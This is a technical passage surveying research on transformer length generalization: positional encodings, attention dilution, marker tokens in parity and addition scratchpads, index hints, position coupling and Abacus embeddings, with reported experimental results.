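The sharpening factor is 1 up to the trained length and only about 1.14 at four times that length, where it raised accuracy from 4% to 97% on a task with several competing keys. The model had evidently kept the ability to find the right token and needed only sharper attention. At sixteen times the trained length, the same adjustment brought accuracy to 48%. *AdaRoPE* argues that one factor for all heads can't be sufficient because different heads need different amounts of sharpening.

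In long texts, a model can also attend to the wrong place, even when its attention is barely diluted. Native Sparse Attention, an architecture that attends to a fixed number of text blocks, kept its attention almost equally concentrated as the text grew. In tests by Hu and colleagues, however, its accuracy at retrieving a single fact dropped from 89% at the trained length to 25% at four times that length. The share of cases in which it ranked the block containing the fact first fell from 29% to 6%.

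For parity, dilution alone should cause a gradual decline. Going from 20 to 40 bits roughly doubles the number of tokens, but in the example above the needed bit would still get most of the attention. An abrupt collapse just past the trained length is easier to explain as a failure to find the right bit.

### Training every position

If untrained positions are the problem, one solution is to train them without using longer examples. The simplest method is a random offset, which starts each example at a random position, such as 300 or 1,200, instead of always at 0. Over many examples, this trains every position vector. But the distances between tokens stay as short as before, so a random offset does little for an encoding that depends on distance.

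Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, went further and spread each example's positions over a much longer range. For a sequence of *n* tokens, they drew *n* different numbers between 1 and 2,048, sorted them and used them as the tokens' positions. Five tokens might receive the positions 31, 402, 407, 1,190 and 1,876. These positions keep the tokens in order, but the gaps between them are random and change throughout training. The network therefore trains on large positions and distances while processing only short sequences.

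The team trained 6,000 models on 15 tasks with sequences of up to 40 tokens and tested them on lengths from 41 to 500. Randomizing the positions raised accuracy by 12.0 percentage points on average. The table gives the best run's results for a relative encoding, averaged over all the longer lengths.

| Task | Ordinary positions | Randomized positions | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a missing item in a repeated string | 54.0% | 100.0% | 50% |
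| Reverse a string | 58.3% | 95.1% | 50% |
| Duplicate a string | 51.7% | 75.1% | 50% |
| Add binary numbers | 54.3% | 64.5% | 50% |
| Parity | 51.8% | 52.2% | 50% |

The gains on the first three tasks are strong evidence that unfamiliar positions cause failures. Accuracy on parity stayed close to chance, but these models answered without a scratchpad and parity doesn't depend on the order of the bits, so better position encodings could not have given them a method for computing it.

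Randomized positions would not fully solve the look-up in the parity scratchpad either. In a 20-bit string with ordinary positions, the needed bit's position number is exactly 20 lower than that of the token the model predicts from. Randomized positions might make the difference 300 at one step and 700 at the next, so the model must use the order of the tokens to work out which bit comes next, instead of subtracting a fixed number.

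Users of the method must also choose a range that exceeds the longest input they expect. A randomized model's attention can still spread too thinly, which Ruoss and colleagues identify as a separate cause of failure that their method does not address.

### Whether absolute encodings can extrapolate

Learned absolute encodings have worked on inputs longer than those seen in training, although Singh and colleagues conclude that absolute encodings "fail structurally at the first unseen position". Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) used learned absolute encodings throughout their main experiments in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*. In one task, the model was given two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and had to count from the first to the second (2, 3, 4, 5) and then stop. Models trained on counts of up to 50 numbers did almost perfectly on counts of 100. Those whose training counts went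 up to 60 or more did almost perfectly on counts of up to 150, the longest tested.

The two results are compatible because the training differed. Zhou and colleagues filled the model's context with several independent examples and shifted the text by a random amount, as is common in training large language models. This trained every position vector, even though each count was short. The test counts were longer, but they used only positions seen in training. Singh and colleagues accept that training on randomized positions removes the defect they describe. Their argument thus applies to untrained position vectors, and a learned absolute encoding need not have any.

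Counting also depends little on position. Each number is one more than the last, and the model can determine when to stop by comparing the last number written with the end point in the prompt, so it never has to find the 37th item in a list. Zhou and colleagues got a similar result for copying. When every token in the string was different, models trained on strings of up to 40 tokens copied strings of 50 perfectly, because they could find their last output token in the input and copy the one after it. When the string consisted of only two repeated symbols, this method no longer worked and the models failed on longer strings.

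Models also failed at addition and parity in their plain formats, doing no better than guessing on inputs five or more tokens longer than those in training. These models had the same encoding and the same shifted training as the ones that could count. Training every position vector is evidently not enough when a model must find a token by its place in the sequence.

Even for counting, models trained on sequences of a single length did not generalize at all, so training needed varied lengths as well as shifted positions.

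### Distances that grow with the input

Han and colleagues offer a reason why better-trained positions may not be enough. They study a single attention head that chooses tokens by position alone. With a relative encoding, a curve κ(*d*) gives the score of a token *d* places back. If the curve has one highest point, at distance *c*, the head reads the token *c* places back in any text longer than *c*.

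Such a head can learn to read the previous token, or the one three places back, in a string of any length. But it cannot learn to copy strings of arbitrary length, because the distance to the token it must copy equals the length of the string. The parity scratchpad requires the same lookup, so a head whose curve peaks at a distance of 20 reads the wrong bit in a 40-bit string. Reversing a string is harder because the distance changes at each step.

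With an absolute encoding, a head can learn to read the first token of any text, however long, if that token's position vector was trained. But if all positions past the trained length share the last trained vector, the head cannot tell the tokens there apart by position, so it cannot follow a target that moves among them.

To test the theory, the team trained small transformers on sequences of up to 20 tokens and tested them on sequences of 30 to 80. They tried each of five position encodings on seven tasks: reading the token one, two, three or five places back, copying, reversing, and reading the first token. The full experiment produced 2,625 measurements. In the models with one layer and one head, 6 of the 35 combinations worked on longer sequences, and the theory classified all 35 correctly. Copying and reversing failed with every encoding.

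The proof covers only one head acting by position. A real transformer has several layers and can also use the content of tokens, so the proof doesn't apply to addition or sorting. A head can also move its peak if the query changes. Singh and colleagues showed this by ending each sequence with a token that specified whether to read one or three places back, and a single head learned to do both.

A deeper network might likewise compute the length of a parity string and adjust its query to read that far back. But training on strings of 10 to 20 bits would train only the queries for those lengths. The network would still have to extend the pattern to 40 bits, and training would not penalize it for failing to do so.

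### Looking for a place or a symbol

*Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias et al., 2026) compares lookup by position with lookup by symbol in two tasks of similar structure. In the number task, each number is how many places the model must jump back. In the letter task, each item is a pair of letters, and the model must jump to an earlier pair that begins with the current pair's second letter. Both tasks require up to four jumps. The team trained a rotary transformer with 12 layers and one head per layer on each task.

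Shuffling the input tokens showed which heads were positional and which were symbolic. A head was positional if its attention stayed on the same places, and symbolic if it followed the tokens to their new places. Accuracy reached its maximum only once the heads had become clearly one or the other. The number task needed both types, whereas the letter task needed only symbolic heads.

The researchers then lengthened the inputs by adding tokens that the model did not have to read, without increasing the length or number of the jumps. The letter model stayed above 90% accuracy up to 850 tokens, 53 times the trained length, while the number model barely worked beyond its trained lengths.

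Their explanation concerns the lead of the right token over its nearest rival, measured in attention score before the weights are computed. In a simple positional head with one speed of rotation, *n* positions correspond to *n* points on a circle. The more points there are, the closer together some of them must be. At least two neighbours are no more than 2π/*n* apart, so the lead can be no greater than about

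1 − cos(2π/*n*) ≈ 2π²/*n*².

This limit is about 0.077 for 16 tokens and 0.002 for 100. A symbolic head instead places each letter at its own angle and needs only a slow rotation, so the letters stay apart over longer inputs. With the eight letters and slow rotation in the paper's illustration, the corresponding limit falls only from about 0.26 to 0.13. Without rotation, as in NoPE, it would not fall. Dilution still affects both kinds of head, because both must spread attention over more tokens as the input grows.

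The same difference appeared in three large commercial models that answered without written reasoning: GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The team gave them worked examples and asked for a single jump. At 32 tokens, every model scored above 88% on the letter version and below 50% on the number version. At 100 tokens, the letter scores were still above 65%, but the number scores were below 10%.

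## Markers in the text that tell the model where to read

If a model has learned to update the parity but can't find the next bit, its accuracy should recover when the text makes that bit easy to find. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested this prediction by changing the layout of the parity scratchpad but not the rule. They fine-tuned three small pretrained language models on strings of 10 to 20 bits and tested them on strings of up to 60. BLOOMZ (560 million parameters) uses ALiBi position encoding, Pythia (410 million) uses rotary encoding, and OPT (350 million) uses learned absolute positions. In the standard layout, where all the parities come after all the bits, writing out the steps was barely better than answering at once.

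### Each bit next to its parity

The first new layout interleaves the two sequences. For the string 1 0 1 0 0 1 1, the text becomes

1 **1** 0 **1** 1 **0** 0 **0** 0 **0** 1 **1** 1 **0**

with the parities in bold. A surrounding program inserts each bit and the model predicts only the parity that follows. The current bit is therefore always the last token, and the previous parity is the token before it, however long the string is.

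With this layout, BLOOMZ generalized perfectly to 60 bits, and the other two models gave similar results. A pretrained transformer can therefore learn the state update from short strings and apply it correctly in strings three times as long. Anil and colleagues had reached a similar result by masking the tokens that a step did not need, but interleaving does not change the attention mechanism. With either method, the model does not have to search for the bit, so neither shows that it could solve the original problem.

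### Random words as markers

The second new layout keeps the bits and the parities apart but links them with matching markers, which Ebrahimi and colleagues call mnemonics. A randomly chosen English word stands before each bit, and the same word stands before the corresponding parity. For the string 1 0 1 1, the text might be:

- Input: fox 1 pen 0 sky 1 cup 1
- Scratchpad: fox 1 pen 1 sky 0 cup 1

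Suppose the scratchpad has just reached "sky". The model can look for the earlier "sky", read the 1 that follows it, and combine this with the previous parity, also 1, to get 0. This look-up is based on content, so it doesn't require the bit's index or its distance from the current position. No word occurs twice in the same input, so there is only one earlier match. Every problem gets a new random selection of words, so the model can't learn that "sky" marks the third bit.

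In one version of the experiment, the surrounding program wrote the markers into the scratchpad, and in the other the model had to write them itself. To get from "pen" to "sky", the model had to find "pen" in the input and move two tokens ahead. Both versions generalized perfectly to 60 bits. The second is stronger evidence because the model tracked its own position throughout.

A marker before every third bit worked about as well as one before every bit, but the benefit began to fade when the gap exceeded five bits. The model could evidently count one or two bits on from a marker but could not reliably count further. The matching also depended partly on the type of marker. Models trained with words as markers did worse when tested with numbers, though accuracy apparently stayed above 70%.

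### Four kinds of marker that fail

Markers make the text longer, distinguish each bit from the others, and connect each bit to its parity. Ebrahimi and colleagues separated these effects by testing four other kinds of marker, all of which failed on longer strings. The table shows them for the string 1 0 1 1. The numeric version uses a for 0 and b for 1 to keep the bits distinct from the numbers.

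| Marker | Input | Scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | # 1 # 0 # 1 # 1 | # 1 # 1 # 0 # 1 |
| Non-aligned | fox 1 pen 0 sky 1 cup 1 | oak 1 jar 1 bee 0 hat 1 |
| Cyclic | red 1 green 0 yellow 1 red 1 | red 1 green 1 yellow 0 red 1 |
| Numeric | 1 b 2 a 3 b 4 b | 1 b 2 b 3 a 4 b |

Constant markers fail even though they add as many tokens as random words do. This rules out the explanations that extra tokens help by giving the network more room for intermediate results or by acting as "attention sinks", tokens that absorb a head's surplus attention.

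Non-aligned markers put a different word next to every bit, but the words in the scratchpad don't match those in the input. This format fails, so giving each bit a unique neighbour is not enough. It is the most informative of the four controls because the missing match is its only difference from the successful format.

Cyclic markers do match, but their failure shows that a match must also be unique. The experiment repeated ten colour names in a fixed order, so each colour appears twice in a string of 20 bits and six times in one of 60. A model that searches for "red" in a long string finds several matches and must use position to select one, which is the problem the markers were meant to remove.

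Numeric markers are matching and unique, so their failure needs a different explanation. Training covers only the numbers 1 to 20, so a longer string introduces numbers, such as 21 and 22, that the model has never used as markers. Every training string also starts at 1, so the model can learn what to do at "7" without learning to match in general. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes, but it shows that a unique label isn't always enough. It also reproduces, with visible tokens, the weakness of absolute position encodings at untrained positions.

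### Attention that scrambles after the 20th bit

Ebrahimi and colleagues also mapped which tokens influenced each parity in a 40-bit string, using a method called gradient × input. It estimates how much a small change to each token's vector would alter the output, then multiplies this by the vector. A correct procedure should produce two diagonal lines on the map, one for the current bit and one for the previous parity. This pattern stayed nearly perfect to the end with markers, but without them the line for the current bit became scrambled after the 20th output (the longest training length was 20 bits).

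This seems to conflict with the finding by Anil and colleagues that errors start in the early steps of long strings. Both results would make sense if the models found the bit in different ways. A model that looks a fixed distance back fails from the first step of a 40-bit string, while one that uses the bit's rank can get through 20 steps. In the mapped string the distance was 40 from the start, so a model that still found the first 20 bits wasn't relying on distance.

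Position encodings may explain why the methods differed. The relative encoding in Anil and colleagues' models represents distance directly, while OPT's absolute positions represent rank more directly. But Ebrahimi and colleagues don't say which model produced the maps. If it was BLOOMZ, which they used for most of their experiments, this explanation is weaker, because BLOOMZ's encoding, ALiBi, is also relative, and the model would have had to derive ranks from the causal mask.

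The measurements also differ, since Anil and colleagues counted wrong parities, whereas an attribution map only estimates influence. A model could rely mostly on the right bit while neighbouring bits still change the answer, so a clean diagonal in the map doesn't prove that the first 20 parities were correct. Measuring the mapped model's accuracy at each step would settle the question. In both accounts, the model loses track of the bit it should read, and the two groups disagree only about when this happens.

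### Looking up an item by its number

Ebrahimi and colleagues draw the broad conclusion that transformers struggle with "random access", the ability to fetch any item by its position. Later experiments tested this ability on its own. In a task called INDEX, the model receives a list and a number *k* and must return item *k*.

Small transformers can learn INDEX at lengths they train on. Altabaa and colleagues trained a separate four-layer model from scratch for each list length up to 256 items, and the models succeeded at every length. Transformers struggle when lists are longer than those they trained on. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 60% at ten times the training length. To fetch item *k*, a head must give it nearly the highest attention score, and small errors in the learned parameters change the difference between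 neighbouring scores. One part of this change grows with *k* and another with *k*², so an error that is harmless at item 20 can be a hundred times larger at item 200. A modified model that stops the *k*² part from growing with the input reached 85%.

*Indexing* (2026) found near-chance accuracy when models trained on 64 bits were tested on 32 or 128. This result is weaker evidence because each model was trained at a single length, so its training did not require a rule that works at other lengths.

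Large pretrained models have the same weakness when they answer immediately. Altabaa and colleagues tested five, which had some success with INDEX on short lists but failed as the lists grew. With written reasoning turned on, GPT-5 solved most of the team's tasks, including INDEX, with up to 128 items. Written reasoning could help by letting a model number the items itself, but the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-5 did this.

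### Marked addition and long carries

When a model loses its place in an addition problem, it adds digits from the wrong columns. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, by a Google DeepMind team, examined models trained without markers on sums of up to 10 digits. On 11-digit sums, the models often added digits next to the correct ones. When the team rewrote the problems to put the two digits of each column together, the models instead wrote results in places next to the correct ones in the answer.

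Zhou and colleagues dealt with this by adding index hints, a letter or other symbol before every digit. Digits with the same place value share a hint, so 54 + 37 = 91 becomes

a5 b4 + a3 b7 = a9 b1.

To fill in the digit after b in the answer, the model finds the two earlier b's and reads the digits that follow them. Induction heads are attention heads that do this kind of look-up. They find an earlier copy of the current token and use the token that followed it, and they form reliably even in simple transformers.

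The hints come from a long, fixed sequence of symbols, and each problem uses a randomly chosen stretch of it. One sum may start at the first symbol and another at the thirtieth. The model therefore sees every hint during training and learns which one follows which, even though no training sum is long enough to use them all. Ebrahimi's numeric markers were not chosen from random stretches in this way.

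The team trained small transformers from scratch, with 20 runs for each training length. Every run without hints had failed on longer sums, but the outcome with hints depended on the carries and on the order in which the model wrote the answer.

A carry passes through a column only if the column's two digits add up to 9, as they do in 10 of the 100 possible pairs. A carry therefore has a one in 100,000 chance of passing through five columns in a row, so random training data contains almost no long chains. On random test sums, models with hints handled longer numbers in both writing orders. The harder test used sums with the longest possible chain, such as 381 + 619 = 1000.

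When the models wrote the units digit first, most runs were perfect on 50-digit sums once training included numbers of more than 40 digits, but no runs generalized when the models wrote the highest digit first.

Writing the units first makes the carry a local matter. Let *s* be the sum of the two digits in the previous column, without any carry, and *w* the digit the model wrote there. The carry into the current column is 1 if

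*s* > 9, or *s* = 9 and *w* = 0,

and 0 otherwise. A column that adds up to 9 gives a written 0 only if it received a carry itself, so the written digit preserves the information that the next step needs. For 381 + 619, with a leading zero on each number:

| Hint | Digits | Column sum | Carry in | Reason for the carry | Written digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 1, 9 | 10 | 0 | first column | 0 |
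| c | 8, 1 | 9 | 1 | previous sum above 9 | 0 |
| b | 3, 6 | 9 | 1 | previous sum 9, written digit 0 | 0 |
| a | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | previous sum 9, written digit 0 | 1 |

Read from the bottom up, the last column gives 1000.

When a sum is written in the usual order, leftmost digit first, that first digit can depend on the last pair of digits. For example, 381 + 619 is 1000, but 380 + 619 is 999. The model must work out the whole chain of carries before it writes anything, and hints don't help with that.

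Zhou and colleagues then changed the training data so that carry chains of every length were equally common. After this training, models that wrote the highest digit first also generalized to long chains, so their earlier failure came at least partly from a shortcut. Checking only a few columns ahead almost always gives the right answer on random sums, and training on those sums therefore rarely penalized it. Removing the addressing problem does not by itself ensure that a model learns the full procedure.

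Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried their random words on addition. They fine-tuned BLOOMZ on numbers of 5 to 10 digits and tested it on numbers of up to 14. Digits of equal place value shared a word, which led the model to the right pairs of digits to add. Padding the shorter number with zeros simplified the format further. Position coupling later paired the digits by giving them the same position number, without adding tokens to the text.

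### A parity scratchpad that lists only the ones

The parity scratchpad that Zhou and colleagues designed also uses hints, but it skips the zeros. For the string 0 0 1 1 0, it reads:

- Input: a0 b0 c1 d1 e0
- Scratchpad: + c − d +

A plus means the count of ones so far is even, and a minus means it is odd. The scratchpad starts with a plus, then lists the hint for each 1 in order, flipping the sign each time. This makes the state update even simpler than before. The only hard part is choosing the next hint, because the model must find its current hint in the input and move on to the next 1.

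Some runs were perfect on 50-bit strings when the maximum training length was 30 bits, and most were when it exceeded 35. Every run succeeded at a maximum of 45 according to the published paper, or 40 according to an earlier version by Zhou and colleagues. But no run generalized significantly with a scratchpad that recorded only the last digit of the number of ones before giving the answer.

The models did worse on longer inputs across the tasks, including those with hints, when they used rotary encoding instead of learned absolute positions. Markers reduce the need for position information but don't remove it, because the model must still read the token next to the marker. Theoretical work on hints, including later work on signpost tokens, is meant to explain which formats make this look-up learnable at every length.

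### From 40 digits to 100, with luck

The Google DeepMind team took marked addition much further. Their best model trained on sums of up to 40 digits and got more than 98% of 100-digit sums entirely right. It wrote the units first, used hints from an ordered set of 102 symbols, and trained on randomized positions. It also used a relative encoding called FIRE, which computes the attention bias between positions *i* and *j* as

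*b*(*i*, *j*) = *f*( ψ(*i* − *j*) / ψ(max(*L*, *i*)) ), with ψ(*x*) = log(*cx* + 1).

Here *f* is a small learned network, and *c* and *L* are learned numbers. Because *i* − *j* is never greater than *i*, the ratio passed to *f* stays between 0 and 1 at every length.

Without hints, every encoding the team tried failed beyond the trained lengths. Models with FIRE or no position encoding did poorly even on 40-digit sums, which were in their training data.

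The gain also depended on how long the training sums were:

| Longest training sum | Longest sum handled well | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 digits | 1.0 |
| 20 digits | 25 digits | 1.25 |
| 30 digits | 45 digits | 1.5 |
| 40 digits | 100 digits | 2.5 |

The 98%, however, is the best of ten runs. All ten used the same training data in the same order and differed only in the random starting values of their parameters. Each reached a training loss close to zero and was perfect at the trained lengths, but their accuracy on 100-digit sums varied widely, and two scored near zero. The team also combined three sets of starting values with five orderings of the data. Changing the order alone could make a large difference, though some starting values gave good results with most orderings. Accuracy on long sums also rose and fell during a single run while accuracy on short ones stayed the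 same.

Anil and colleagues had seen similar variation in parity models with different learning rates and batch sizes. Here the settings were identical, so the differences in what the models learned were due to chance alone. A marker makes a general method available, but a model may still learn a different one. Using larger models didn't solve the problem. A model with 5 million parameters reached 80% on 100-digit sums, higher than one with 268 million. Stronger regularization, which discourages a network from fitting its data too closely, reduced the variation only slightly.

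The remaining errors suggest that the better models usually kept track of which column they were adding. Excluding the two failed runs, more than 90% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, whereas a model that had slipped by a column would get many digits wrong. Carries made no significant difference to the error rate, but this is weak evidence about long chains of carries, because the test numbers were random and fewer than one in a thousand random 100-digit sums contains a carry that passes through five columns in a row. Models with other position encodings often misjudged where the sum began or ended and stopped too early.

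### Markers without pretraining

Ebrahimi and colleagues also trained BLOOMZ from random starting values, without its pretraining on ordinary text, and the markers had no effect. They suggest that a model needs two skills to use a marker: finding the matching word anywhere in the text and then reading the token next to it. The second skill may carry over to longer strings only if the model learned it from natural language.

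Models don't always need pretraining to learn to use markers on longer inputs. The models of Zhou and colleagues learned to do so without it, as did the models that added 100-digit numbers. The parity experiments differ from these in several ways besides pretraining.

| | Ebrahimi and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 560 million parameters, ALiBi | six layers, learned absolute positions |
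| Training lengths | 10 to 20 bits | 1 bit up to a maximum of 25 to 45 |
| Test lengths | up to 60 bits | 50 bits |
| Markers | random words in no order | a stretch of an ordered block |
| Scratchpad | one entry per bit | one entry per 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.001, falling to 0.000001 |

Training length may be the most important of these. Zhou and colleagues report perfect runs only when the maximum training length was 30 bits or more, and on addition problems, hints did not help models handle longer inputs when training stopped at 10 digits. These results suggest that a randomly initialized model trained on at most 20 bits should fail at 60, whatever the reason.

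The learning rate may be another cause. Ebrahimi and colleagues list a single rate for parity, one millionth, and the only change they mention for the untrained model is twice as many passes through the data. That rate suits fine-tuning a network that is already trained, but it is very low for training one from scratch. A shortage of examples is a less likely cause, since the model processed about four million strings.

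Some markers are also harder to learn to use than others. When the markers form an ordered block, a model can learn that c follows b and write the next hint in a sum without consulting the input. Random words have no order to learn, and a network without pretraining must learn to match each of a large pool of words. Pretraining on text would give a model much of this practice in advance, because names and phrases recur constantly in text.

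Even content-based look-up doesn't automatically extend to longer inputs. Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to find an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and report the symbol after it, which is the operation that markers rely on. They trained on sequences of up to 32 symbols and tried 27 combinations of model size and position encoding. Only five combinations had any run that stayed accurate up to 256 symbols.

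## Position coupling and Abacus embeddings

Index hints help a model match up digits, but they double the length of the text. The model also has to write the hints and learn that each one belongs to the token after it. Position coupling supplies the same information through the position encoding. An ordinary absolute encoding gives every token its own position number. *Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) instead gives the same number to tokens that belong together, such as the units digits of two numbers and their sum.

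### One sum, token by token

Take 653 + 49 = 702. The team pads the numbers with zeros, which gives 653 + 049 = 0702, and reverses the answer, so the model writes 2070. One marker opens the sequence and another closes it. If the numbering happens to start at 6, the tokens get these position numbers:

| Token | start | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 | end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
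| Number | 0 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 0 |

The units digits 3, 9 and 2 are all numbered 8, the tens digits are numbered 7, and the hundreds digits are numbered 6. The last digit of the answer has no counterpart in the numbers being added and gets 5. The plus and equals signs get 9 because they are next to a digit numbered 8.

Suppose the model has written 2 and 0 and must now write the 7. Its most recent token, the 0, has the number 7. The digits to add are the ones numbered 6, one lower, which are 6 and 0. To find out whether there is a carry, the model needs the column it has just finished, whose digits share the number 7: 5, 4 and the written 0. Call these *a*, *b* and *c*. If that column received a carry *x* and passed on a carry *y* (each either 0 or 1), then *c* = *a* + *b* + *x* − 10*y*, and so

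*a* + *b* − *c* = 10*y* − *x*.

The result is 10 or 9 if the column passes on a carry, and 0 or −1 if it does not. Here 5 + 4 − 0 = 9, so there is a carry, and the model writes 6 + 1 = 7. The whole sum goes like this:

| Most recent token | Digits one number lower | Their sum | *a* + *b* − *c* at the same number | Carry | Written digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| = (9) | 3, 9 | 12 | no digits yet | 0 | 2 |
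| 2 (8) | 5, 4 | 9 | 3 + 9 − 2 = 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 (7) | 6, 0 | 6 | 5 + 4 − 0 = 9 | 1 | 7 |
| 7 (6) | none | 0 | 6 + 0 − 7 = −1 | 0 | 0 |

This task has no separate scratchpad, because the reversed answer already holds the record that the next step needs.

The number of tokens between the current position and the digits the model needs changes from step to step and grows with the length of the numbers. Position coupling gives those digits a position number that is always the same as the current one or one lower, whether the sum has three digits or two hundred. Han and colleagues found that a single attention head could learn this kind of fixed distance for every length.

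The numbering starts at a random number in each training example, so that short sums also train the vectors for high numbers. At test time it starts at a fixed number, such as 1. The highest number in the main experiments was 202, which is exactly enough for a 200-digit sum: 200 for the columns, one for the extra digit of the answer and one for the plus and equals signs.

### Up to 200 digits

Cho and colleagues trained one-layer, four-head transformers from scratch and counted a length as solved if the median exact-match accuracy over eight runs exceeded 95%.

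| Longest training sum | Longest sum solved |
|---|---|
| 10 digits | 70 digits |
| 20 digits | 135 digits |
| 30 digits | 200 digits (longest tested) |
| 40 digits | 200 digits (longest tested) |

In a separate experiment, training on up to 160 digits gave strong results on 500-digit sums, while training on up to 80 did not. These results are medians, so they are much more reliable than the earlier success at 100 digits with index hints, which was the best of ten runs. However, the team evaluated the model from each run that had the lowest loss on 200-digit sums, which makes the results look better even though those sums weren't used in training.

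Models with ordinary, uncoupled position numbers and the same random start failed on longer sums, so the random start alone did not produce this success. NoPE models failed too. Index hints did better than either but fell short of coupling. One-layer models with hints could not learn the training sums, while six-layer ones did not get past 50 digits and failed completely from 70. The original code for index hints was unavailable, so the team wrote its own version, and a better-tuned one might have worked on longer sums. Hints also double the length of a sequence, which can quadruple the time and memory needed for training.

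After training on up to 30 digits, models with one to five layers did about equally well. Six-layer models did slightly worse, although their best runs were still nearly perfect at 200 digits. The team suspects that a network with more capacity than the task requires is more likely to learn a shortcut. Consistent with this, larger models did better than small ones when the numbers were neither padded nor reversed, a format that makes the procedure more complicated.

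The method also worked for copying and reversing, two tasks on which models had failed with every encoding Han and colleagues tested. One-layer models trained on strings of up to 40 digits handled 300-digit strings almost perfectly.

### An adder with two heads

Cho and colleagues proved that a very small network is enough for addition in this format. If each token's vector has *d* entries, with *d* at least 21, there is a transformer with one layer and two heads that correctly adds any two numbers of up to

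2^⌊(*d* − 17)/2⌋ − 2

digits. With *d* = 57, this is more than a million digits. (The proof leaves out the normalization steps found in real transformers.)

The construction represents each position number *k* by a list *v*ₖ of *P* entries, each either 1 or −1, that spells out *k* − 1 in binary. For two such lists,

*v*ₖ · *v*ₖ = *P*, but *v*ₖ · *v*ₗ ≤ *P* − 2 whenever *k* ≠ *l*.

Every token carries both *v*ₖ and *v*ₖ₊₁. The first head compares the *v*ₖ of the most recent token with the *v*ₖ₊₁ of every token in the text, and these match exactly when the other token's number is one lower. The second head compares *v*ₖ with *v*ₖ and so finds the tokens with the same number. Multiplying all scores by a constant *M* gives the matching tokens a lead of at least 2*M*. To keep attention from spreading over the rest of a text of *N* tokens, it is enough that

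*M* ≥ ½ ln(*N* − 1) + 3.

So the lead must grow with the logarithm of the length, as in the earlier discussion of attention dilution, but the designer can fix *M* in advance for the longest sum the network should handle.

The start marker also always gets the full score, so at most steps the first head divides its attention equally among the marker and the two digits of the next column. The marker's value is zero, so multiplying the head's output by three gives the sum of those digits. When no digits remain, the marker gets all the attention and the sum is zero. The second head computes *a* + *b* + *c* for the finished column in a similar way. The small network that follows the attention step converts this into *a* + *b* − *c*, determines whether there is a carry and selects the digit to write.

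To see whether training arrives at the same solution, the team examined a one-layer, two-head model trained on sums with at most five digits. On average over 10,000 six-digit sums, one head attended to the two digits of the next column and the other to the three digits of the finished column, much as in the construction. This is good evidence that ordinary training can arrive at the column-by-column method. But these sums were only one digit longer than the longest in training, and an attention map shows which tokens a head attends to but not how the network uses them.

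A network this shallow needs some source of position information. With one layer and no position encoding, it predicts the same first digit of the answer regardless of the order of the tokens before the equals sign. The team calculated that such a network could get at most 6.2% of three-digit sums and 0.13% of five-digit sums right.

### Abacus embeddings

McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, arrived independently at nearly the same method. A program scans the text for runs of digits and counts the digits within each run. Each count has a learned vector, the Abacus embedding, which the network adds to the digit's own vector. Both the question and the answer have their numbers written backwards, so the first digit of a number is always the units digit and no padding is necessary. For example,

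98282 + 3859172 = 2787472

stands for 28,289 + 2,719,583 = 2,747,872. The 9, the first 3 and the first 2 of the answer are all first digits, so they share a vector.

During training, the count starts at a random number β, as in position coupling. Here β is between 1 and *k*, where *k* is normally 100. The digits of each number get β, β + 1, β + 2 and so on, with the same β for every number in the problem. At test time, β is 1.

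The team trained 16-layer models on sums of up to 20 digits, each for one day on a single graphics processor, then tested them on numbers of up to 100 digits, including pairs of unequal length. A standard transformer with Abacus embeddings got 92.9% of the answers entirely correct, averaged over three runs. Adding input injection and looping raised this to 99.1%. Input injection feeds the original token vectors into every layer again, so later layers don't depend on earlier ones to preserve them. Looping runs the same layers several times. The best model that applied 16 layers in total, counting repeats, had eight layers and ran them twice, so it had about half as many parameters as a model with 16 separate layers.

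The trained vectors set a hard limit on length. With *k* = 101, five models reached at least 95% on sums of 120 digits, six times the trained length. A 20-digit sum can have a 21-digit answer, so a count that starts at 101 can end at 121, which is also the highest count a 120-digit sum can need. Any higher count would require an untrained vector.

Abacus embeddings also help only with the kind of length they encode. An Abacus vector marks a digit's place within its number, but not the number's place in a list. For sorting, the team trained eight-layer models on lists of up to ten numbers with up to ten digits each. When the numbers grew to as many as 30 digits, Abacus models sorted 69% of the lists correctly, compared with 55% for models using the relative encoding FIRE. When the lists grew to as many as 30 numbers, Abacus models sorted only 10% correctly, compared with 21% for FIRE. In multiplication,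 looped models with Abacus embeddings were nearly perfect on the trained sizes, up to 15 digits, but almost always wrong on larger ones.

### The parity scratchpad with coupled positions

A token can have more than one position number. For the task of counting the mines around each empty cell of a Minesweeper board, Cho and colleagues gave each cell one number for its row and another for its column. After training on boards of up to 9 by 9 cells, the models completed more than 98% of 12-by-12 boards correctly. Adding many numbers and multiplying two long ones also involve more than one dimension, but they require the model to keep intermediate results as well. A second paper by part of the same team, *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024), therefore combined coupling with scratchpads.

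Its first test was the standard parity scratchpad of Anil and colleagues. For the input 0 1 0 1, the scratchpad lists the running parities 0 1 1 0. The input bits get the position numbers 2 3 4 5, the equals sign gets 1, and the parities get 2 3 4 5 again. The next bit to read therefore always has a number one higher than that of the most recent token, however long the string is.

The team trained six-layer models from scratch. Without a scratchpad, accuracy fell to chance just past the trained lengths, whether the models used NoPE, rotary encoding or FIRE. Writing out the steps in a scratchpad helped the NoPE and FIRE models, which did well up to about 35 bits. Models with both a scratchpad and coupled positions were nearly perfect up to 100 bits. The score depends only on the final parity, but a 1% error rate per step would have reduced accuracy at 100 bits to little better than chance.

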